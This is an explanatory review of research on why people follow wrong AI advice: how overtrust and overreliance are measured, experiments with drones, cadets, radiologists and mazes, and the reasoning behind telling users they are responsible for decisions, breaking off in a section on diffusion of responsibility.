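# Overtrust in AI systems, and whether telling users they are responsible reduces it

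## What do overtrust and inappropriate compliance mean, and how are they measured?

People who make decisions with the help of an AI system sometimes act on its advice when the advice is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. A large language model had generated the citations, and the lawyers did not know they were fake. A search for the case names would have shown that the cases did not exist.

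Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures. They found that incidents in which people relied on a system without adequate checking became more numerous between 2015 and 2025. Because language models did the classifying and the database includes only reported incidents, the count is weak evidence of how often ordinary users make this mistake.

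One simple remedy for overtrust is a *responsibility message*, which tells users that the decision is theirs or that they must answer for its consequences. An *error warning* tells users that the AI system can be wrong, without mentioning who is responsible. A responsibility message is meant to raise *felt responsibility*, the degree to which a person regards a decision and its outcome as their own. Felt responsibility may drop when people share a task (*diffusion of responsibility*). *Accountability* is more than a feeling of responsibility because it obliges a person to explain and justify the decision to someone else. Whether a responsibility message works depends on what counts as success, and the field's terms for this need clarifying.

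### Trust, compliance and outcome

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adopts Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Compliance* is the act of following the system's recommendation, and the outcome is whether the resulting decision was right. In principle, these three can vary separately. For example, a lawyer who is suspicious of an AI-written brief may still file it unchecked because the deadline is minutes away, while a lawyer who trusts the brief may file it unchecked and be lucky that it is correct.

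*Overtrust* is more trust in a system than its reliability on the task warrants. *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues that grew out of a 2020 workshop, reports a somewhat wider definition by Wagner and co-workers. Under their definition, a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that it will fail, the loss if it does, or both. Someone can therefore know a system's error rate exactly and still overtrust it, because she wrongly thinks an error would be harmless.

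A user's compliance with bad advice is weak evidence of overtrust. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, hold that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also influence the decision. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's suggestion because it still looks like the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

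In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own reports of relying on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Aroyo and colleagues describe a starker case from research on robots. In an experiment by Salem and co-workers, a robot's erratic behaviour affected how reliable and trustworthy people thought it was, but not their willingness to carry out its odd requests, some of which damaged property or leaked information. In another experiment, by Robinette and co-workers, people in a staged emergency tended to follow a robot that had malfunctioned earlier and disregard the emergency signs. Aroyo and colleagues present such findings as part of the literature on overtrust. But because compliance in Salem's experiment stayed the same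 when people's trust in the robot changed, something besides trust presumably influenced it, and that may have been deference to the experimenter.

A message meant to reduce overtrust may lower people's trust without changing their behavior, or it may lead them to check the AI's output without changing their trust. Questionnaires about trust cannot show which has happened.

Compliance is *inappropriate* when the recommendation is wrong, or when the user had good reason to check it and did not. Checking AI advice against other information before acting on it is called *verification*. A lawyer who has reason to suspect an AI's citations but files them unchecked complies inappropriately, even if the citations are genuine. Experiments seldom capture such cases because they score advice only as right or wrong. They mostly count *overreliance*, which is accepting wrong AI advice, and *underreliance*,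 which is rejecting right AI advice. *Appropriate reliance* means telling right advice from wrong and accepting or rejecting it accordingly.

### The human-AI team and the two forms of automation bias

A person and an AI system that work on the same decision form a *human-AI team*. Usually the AI recommends and the person decides. The aim is for the team to do better than either the AI or the person would alone, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) call complementary performance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. This is hard to achieve; Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two partners. If the AI is right in 75% of cases and the person accepts every recommendation, the team is also right in 75% of cases. The person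 improves on that only if their rejections remove more errors than they introduce.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It has two classic forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the system failed to flag. Suppose a program marks suspicious spots on X-rays. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she orders a biopsy of a harmless spot because the program marked it, and an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the program left it unmarked. The lawyers with their six citations made an error of commission.

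In most experiments on AI advice, the system gives an answer in every case. If it misses a tumour, the screen shows the advice "no tumour", and the user's omission is scored as accepting wrong advice. This makes measurement easier, but researchers can learn rather little from these experiments about users who have stopped looking wherever the system raises no flag.

### The usual experiment and its measures

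In the standard design, the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. This design comes from older research on how people take advice from one another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them used this sequence or a longer version of it. Four used a concurrent design, in which the advice is on the screen from the start (some studies used both).

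Schemmer and colleagues explain why the first answer is worth having. When a final answer agrees with wrong advice, it makes a difference whether the AI talked the person out of a correct judgement or the person would have made the same mistake unaided. Without a first answer the two look identical. They therefore set aside all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and build two ratios from the rest. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four outcomes that remain. A user whose first answer was wrong and who receives right advice can adopt it (correct AI reliance) or ignore it (incorrect self-reliance). A user whose first answer was right and who receives wrong advice can hold firm (correct self-reliance) or give way (over-reliance). The two ratios follow directly, and *Explain To Decide* (2023) sets out the same divisions:

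Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases first wrong, then corrected by right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases first right, then held against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and a user with perfect discernment scores 1 on each. The table lists the other common measures, which are simpler, and how many of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used each.

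| Measure | Formula | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | as above | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | as above | 9 |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 8 |
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 8 |
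| Switching rate | first answers changed after the advice ÷ all decisions | 8 |

Where the answer is a number, such as a price or a probability, researchers can also use the *weight of advice*:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first estimates 100, reads advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Like the agreement and switching rates, the weight measures how far people moved, regardless of whether they moved towards the truth.

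An example shows how the ratios differ from the plain overreliance rate. Suppose a user judges 100 two-option cases, of which the AI gets 80 right. Before seeing the advice, she is right in 50 of these 80 and wrong in 30. After seeing it, she corrects 12 of the 30, so her RAIR is 12/30, or 0.4. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, she is right at first in 10 and keeps her answer in 6 of them, so her RSR is 6/10, or 0.6. In the other 10, she starts with the same wrong answer as the AI, and we assume she keeps it. Her overreliance rate is then 14/20, or 70%, but the advice caused only 4 of those 14 errors. Her final score is 68, above the 60 she would have had alone but below the AI's 80.

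Schoeffer and colleagues object that the ratios require an independent first answer, which many real decisions lack, and that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. The ratios can also rest on very few decisions. If an experiment has 16 cases and the AI is right in three quarters of them, each person receives wrong advice four times. RSR counts only those of the four where the person's first answer was right, so one or two decisions may determine an individual's score.

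A deeper objection, from Guo and colleagues, is that counting how often people accept wrong advice doesn't separate bad luck from misjudgement. A user deciding whether to follow advice has to judge how likely the AI is to be right and how likely she is to be right herself. Following wrong advice is mostly bad luck if the two chances were about equal, but a serious misjudgement if she was much more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the level of reliance, which is the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, from how a rational person would update their beliefs after seeing the case and the recommendation.

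Researchers have not settled on common definitions. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three views of appropriate reliance in the literature, and their comparison shows that the same behavior can be classified differently under each. When a person starts with the wrong answer, gets correct advice and takes it, this is "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. Schemmer and colleagues classify it as "correct AI reliance". It is "beneficial over-reliance" on a third view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed to capture technology's influence on its users. Comparing overreliance figures across papers requires checking their denominators first. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and most measures assume a fixed right answer, which makes them a poor fit for a long chatbot reply that is half right.

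### Less compliance, or better discrimination?

Suppose now that a message makes people follow AI advice less often. It may have made them more reluctant in general, or it may have made them better at spotting the wrong advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, keeps the two apart. Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have applied it to the detection of AI errors. Treat right advice as the signal. Let H be the share of right advice that a user follows, and F the share of wrong advice that the user follows. Then

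discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into its place on the standard normal curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1). A user who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, however much or little they follow. A higher c means more reluctance to follow anything.

If an AI is right in 75 of 100 two-option cases, and a user follows 90% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice, the user would get 75 cases right. Of these, 67.5 come from following right advice and 7.5 from rejecting wrong advice, since rejecting the wrong option leaves only the right one.

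| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 90% | 70% | 85% | 75 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Message A | 80% | 60% | 75% | 70 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Message B | 88% | 40% | 76% | 81 | 1.43 | −0.46 |

Message A cuts overreliance by ten percentage points, so an experimenter who reported only that figure could claim a success. But it also lowers the user's score by five points, to below what the AI would have scored alone. Message B raises the user's score above both its earlier level and the AI's. Overall compliance falls almost equally under the two messages, to 75% and 76%, so a fall in compliance does not by itself show that a message helped.

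Message A also makes the user slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, but it would have lowered her score even without this effect. If d′ had stayed at 0.76 and she had only become cautious enough to follow 60% of wrong advice, she would have followed about 84% of right advice and scored about 73, still below 75. Because right advice is three times as common as wrong advice, following one percentage point less of the right advice lowers the score three times as much as following one percentage point less of the wrong advice raises it. If the AI were right only half the time, message A would not change the score, and if the AI were worse than that, the message would help.

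The score counts all mistakes equally, but in some settings following wrong advice is much worse than rejecting right advice, which could justify using message A. Per 100 cases, the message prevents 2.5 errors of the first kind and adds 7.5 of the second, so it does more good than harm only where the first kind is more than three times as bad. That may sometimes be true, but the experimenter has to argue for it, because a fall in overreliance alone doesn't show it.

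Users with the same rate of compliance can differ widely in how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and users who follow two thirds of its advice. If they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, they are right in every case. If every recommendation they reject is right, they are right in only a third of cases. Schemmer and colleagues point out that users can get better at telling right advice from wrong only if the AI's errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise. If the errors are random and undetectable, the best policy, which no message to users can improve on, is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate.

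The 2026 experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows the same problem with interfaces that raised compliance. Its 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. They received advice from a language model, GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right for exactly 75% of them. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. The others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, a written explanation, or both.

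Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the most basic display to 66.9% with the most detailed. Mishra and colleagues call this figure "appropriate reliance", although it is the share of final decisions that were right. Participants followed 67.8% of right advice with the most basic display and 77.4% with the most detailed, while their rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The differences on wrong advice across the four groups were too small for the experiment to establish. In the formula above, these pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.31 and 0.38, both very low. People mostly just agreed with the AI more, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Every group would have been more accurate still if it had accepted all the advice.

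The separate verdicts had their effect when they agreed with each other. Showing them in those cases raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and cut the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement carried no information about whether the AI was right, but participants received no feedback and could not discover this. Participants also gave no answers before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many abandoned a correct judgement because of it. Judged by accuracy, the fullest display was the best of the four. A responsibility message could well have the opposite effect, making people follow less advice, whether right or wrong. If an experiment reported only responses to wrong advice, that would look like an improvement.

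## How often do people follow wrong AI advice, and why?

In recent experiments, people followed anywhere from under a tenth to well over half of the AI's wrong recommendations. Much of the difference probably comes from how sure people are of their own answers and how easily they can check the AI's.

### The drone-strike experiments

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether a simulated drone should fire a missile. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for civilian allies. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a robot gave its opinion. They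 then answered and rated their confidence again, the robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and they chose to fire or withdraw.

The robot's opinions were random. Its software did not process the photographs, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer in half the rounds, regardless of whether that answer was right. Participants did not know this, and they never learned whether they had chosen correctly. Before the task, the robot told them that it could make mistakes, which is an error warning, and that the final decisions were up to them, which is a responsibility message. Because every participant heard both, the experiments measured how much people deferred after hearing the statements, but not whether the statements made any difference.

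To make the stakes feel real, the researchers also showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They explained that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates sat in a room with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. In the second, 423 American adults took part online with either the same projected humanoid or one of two versions of a machine that did not look human.

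| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answer kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answer reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answer after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Final decision to fire or withdraw went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The fall in accuracy applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so their accuracy can hardly have changed. Over all 12 rounds, the loss was probably about half as large, around 9 and 12 percentage points. *Study* (2024), UC Merced's news release, reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the percentages are shares of decisions, and some people may have changed their minds much more often than others.

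Participants were more likely to abandon a first answer if it was wrong. They were also more likely to abandon "enemy" than "ally", which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. Although the robot's agreement was random, participants who kept an answer after it agreed raised their confidence by an average of 16 points in both experiments.

### Cadets, doctors and an evacuation

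Holbrook and colleagues tested undergraduates and online volunteers, and they call for tests with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to this by testing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

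The main analysis covered AI advice on the easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and beliefs about and background in AI. Across all the trials analysed, including those with right advice, people followed wrong advice in 9.0% of the public's trials and 3.9% of the cadets'. Both groups rejected right advice at similar rates, in 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets', so the cadets seem to have been better at telling right advice from wrong rather than warier of all advice.

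Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52%, barely above chance, so the cadets had better grounds for standing by their first answers. The statistical adjustment accounts for this, but only through five practice rounds per person. The cadets also took part three years later, in 2025, when many more people had seen language models make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's attitudes to AI advice may still have changed.

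Experts also follow wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis and describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

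| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. But the researchers invented the suggestions, and a system in clinical use would be wrong far less often. The ratings also didn't affect any patient's treatment. The results show that specialists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how many mammograms they misread because of it in ordinary screening.

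A smaller experiment in the same review examined errors of omission. Ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cases with a cancer that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that people look less carefully where the AI flags nothing.

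People also follow wrong advice from language models. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial included no physicians without the course, so it cannot show whether the course helped. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice they received.

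Robinette and co-workers reported a similar effect in 2016, when they tested a robot in a staged emergency. Holbrook's participants could not have found out that their robot was useless, but some of Robinette's followed theirs even after watching it malfunction. Those who suspected a drill, however, may have assumed that the experimenters would not let a robot lead them into danger.

We cannot infer from any of these experiments how often people follow wrong advice at work. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and was not particularly stressful. No one died if a participant chose wrongly, and participants did not have to defend their choices to a superior. They also dealt with the robot for only 12 rounds. In UC Merced's account, Holbrook suggests that the findings could apply to police officers deciding whether to use lethal force and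 to paramedics deciding whom to treat first. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test either situation.

The bias could go either way, because real consequences may make people check more, while routine and workload may make them check less. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures on RisCanvi, a system that rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest overreliance on a large scale but don't prove it, because the 3.2% covers all the system's ratings, including the right ones, and nobody knows what the officials would have decided without the system.

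### Uncertainty about one's own judgment

Holbrook's participants changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 for answers they later reversed and 66 for answers they kept when the robot disagreed. In the second, the averages were 50 and 67. After participants changed an answer, their confidence was almost unchanged at 48 in the first experiment and about 4 points higher in the second, so they often followed the robot without being convinced that it was right.

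This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not manipulate how certain participants were. Differences between experiments are consistent with it. Members of the public in the study by Kahn and colleagues could look at the aircraft and compare it with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a picture shown for two-thirds of a second. The members of the public followed wrong advice far less often than Holbrook's participants reversed their answers. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and Holbrook's reversal rate includes cases in which the robot happened to be right.

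It is also sensible for people who think their own answers are no better than guesses to follow any adviser who does better than chance. Holbrook's participants mistakenly assumed that the robot did. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred otherwise, since the robot disagreed with them half the time and had said that it could be wrong.

But this would have been hard to infer. Suppose that a participant is right with probability *p*, the robot is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. Then

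chance of disagreement = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

With *p* at 0.72, as in the first experiment, a robot that was right 80% of the time would disagree in about 37% of rounds, or 4.4 out of 12. The random robot disagreed in 6 rounds. Without feedback, nobody could reliably tell a good adviser from a useless one by one or two extra disagreements. The participants overtrusted the robot, but they had little evidence that it was unreliable.

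### The cost of checking

Some people who follow wrong advice could have found the error but decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that looking for it was not worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice of this kind. They set out the argument in words, but a simple version of it is that a person checks if

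(*q* − *r*) × *B* > *C*

where *r* is the chance that the AI is right, *q* is the chance of being right after checking, *B* is what a right answer is worth to the person, and *C* is the cost of checking in time and effort. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking raises this to 95%, and a right answer is worth $1, then checking is worth up to 15 cents of effort. If the AI improves to 94%, checking is worth only one cent.

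People may therefore check a better AI less and miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, people who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong advice on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. This fits the account, since a larger maze takes longer to check. Larger mazes are also harder to solve, however, so the result does not fully separate the effect of checking effort from the effect of uncertainty.

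Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the line. The drawing reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, where following the line saved the most work compared with solving the maze unaided. It made no clear difference on the small and medium mazes. In later studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check.

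In a maze study with 114 people, overreliance on the AI fell as the payment for a right answer rose. This isolates the motive to check better than the other studies do, because a higher payment doesn't make the maze or the AI's advice easier to understand. It suggests that at least some overreliance comes from people who could have caught the error. Someone who feels less responsible for a decision may likewise care less about getting it right.

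People sometimes check AI advice very little. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option as proof of reading. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

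Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, about the same as the AI's 73%, and people who decided quickly did no worse than those who took their time. These results count against Spillner and colleagues' initial suspicion that participants had not taken the task seriously. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with participants' own correct answers, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people took about 46% less time over the final choice when the AI agreed with them. Spending less time on these cases is efficient, but it offers no protection when the person and the AI make the same mistake.

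### Expectations of accuracy, and confident wording

People may also follow an AI because they expect machines to be accurate. In Holbrook's second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had seen no evidence of how well either had done. The more highly they rated the robot relative to themselves, the more often they reversed their answers when it disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people deferred at least partly because they thought the robot was competent. But participants gave these ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot highly because they had just deferred to it for 12 rounds.

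Giving people the same advice and changing only its supposed source is a better way to test whether they follow it because they expect machines in particular to be accurate. Sánchez reports an experiment in which physicians received identical wrong advice from what they thought was either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Kahn and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in either of their groups. The young, educated members of the public changed their answers in 12.1% of cases after advice from an AI and 11.1% after advice from a human analyst, while the cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1% of cases. People seem to respond to how competent they think an adviser is, and calling the adviser an AI does not by itself add much.

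Language models may make automation bias worse because they write fluently and sound confident even when they are wrong. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study in the review that tested it directly. Such a test would require giving people the same wrong advice in hesitant and in confident wording.

The closest evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that this was still in progress. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the stronger description (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly responded to it (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be in ordinary use, since a well-tested system is usually more accurate. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description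 did not indicate whether the advice was right. The cadets' sensitivity to such claims could therefore also leave them exposed to a developer who exaggerates how well a system has been tested.

### Judging before or after the advice

If people see an AI's assessment before they have formed their own view, it may act as an anchor, a starting point from which they adjust too little. Agudo and colleagues tested this with criminal cases. Participants read witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence and saw an assessment from a fictitious AI, which was wrong in one case out of three. About half the participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment and then give their own judgment. The others gave their own judgment first.

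In the first experiment, 150 participants judged three cases, the last of which came with a wrong assessment. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. But judging first gave little protection once people saw the wrong assessment. When they had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% of those who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

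Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first and 15 of the 76 who did not fully accepted the wrong assessment. Most of the other errors were compromises. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and 32 people in the first group and 35 in the second chose "medium" when the evidence pointed clearly one way and the AI the other. Counting only full acceptance would have missed much of the AI's influence.

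A second experiment, with 260 participants and nine cases, used less ambiguous statements and a scale of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who judged after seeing it said 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Again the order made no clear difference to compliance. At least one of the three wrong assessments was accepted by 21.1% of those who judged first and 24.2% of the others.

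So the order affected the judgments people made on their own, but hardly affected whether they gave in once they saw the advice. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and co-workers that found a stronger effect. In that experiment, which was about choosing healthier meals, people who judged first followed wrong advice less often. But Holbrook's participants always judged first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Committing to an answer may help only people who are confident enough to defend it.

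### Social influence

People may go along with others because they treat others' opinions as evidence, which psychologists call *informational influence*, or because they want acceptance or fear disapproval, which is called *normative influence*. Better information about an AI's accuracy should help with the first but may do nothing about the second.

Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, tried to measure the two separately. Sixty online participants played an assistant physician who had to choose between two diagnoses. They saw one symptom, which pointed to the correct disease two times out of three, and the opinions of one to three colleagues, human or AI, who were also right two times out of three. All the evidence was equally good, so who gave an opinion should have made no difference. If both diseases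 are equally likely at the outset, and *a* pieces of evidence favour disease A while *b* favour disease B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A) = 2^(*a* − *b*) ÷ (1 + 2^(*a* − *b*))

A is 67% likely if it has one more piece of evidence than B, 80% likely if it has two more, and 89% likely if it has three more. The researchers counted people's response to this evidence as informational influence, and any weight people gave an adviser beyond what the formula allows as normative influence.

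On this measure, AI advisers had about as much informational influence as human ones but less normative influence. In a second study, where the advisers differed in accuracy, participants no longer gave human advice extra weight. They also gave advice in general less weight than its accuracy warranted. But Zhong and colleagues define normative influence rather broadly. Someone who doubted that an AI could match a human physician would also give its advice less weight, even without wanting human approval. Still, the results suggest that people follow an AI mainly because they treat its advice as evidence.

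Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni, which suggest that a more humanlike AI can have less social influence. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and could change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less they changed their answers. In another experiment, participants faced moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them. They liked a humanlike voice agent better but listened more to a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, saying that people see machines as more objective than humans.

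Her other two experiments tested advice less directly. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other, participants became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. In a driving simulation with a self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent. The size of these effects is unclear because Georgia Tech's account gives no figures.

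Holbrook and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid robot disagreed with them, 68.9% when the talking machine did not look human, and 65.1% when a machine gave its verdicts as text. The human appearance seems not to have increased reversals, and conversation seems to have increased them only a little. A humanlike manner may help or hurt depending on the task, so designers of AI systems can't assume that people will follow the personality they like best.

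### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct AI advice. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, both cadets and the public did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, but they acknowledge that they measured only whether people kept their first answer. Some may have kept it because they distrusted the AI, and others because they were confident in themselves.

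People do not always benefit from access to a good language model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources had a median score of 76%, and those who could not had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial did not measure which of these happened, so it does not show how much good advice the physicians saw and rejected.

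Rejecting a correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

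## Why might telling users that they are responsible help?

People sometimes follow wrong AI advice that they could have caught, because looking for an error does not seem worth the effort. Those who propose responsibility messages hope to change this. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Sharing a decision with an AI system lowers the user's felt responsibility.
2. A message that the decision is the user's own raises it again.
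3. A user who feels more responsible verifies the advice.
4. Verification exposes the error.

Telling users they are responsible could make them feel more responsible even if sharing the decision with an AI had not made them feel less so, though there would then be less responsibility to restore. But the message can help users tell right advice from wrong only if it makes them feel more responsible, they then check the advice, and checking reveals the error.

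### Diffusion of responsibility and social loafing

The idea that sharing a task makes people feel less responsible comes from research on groups of people. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, where they heard one of the group apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

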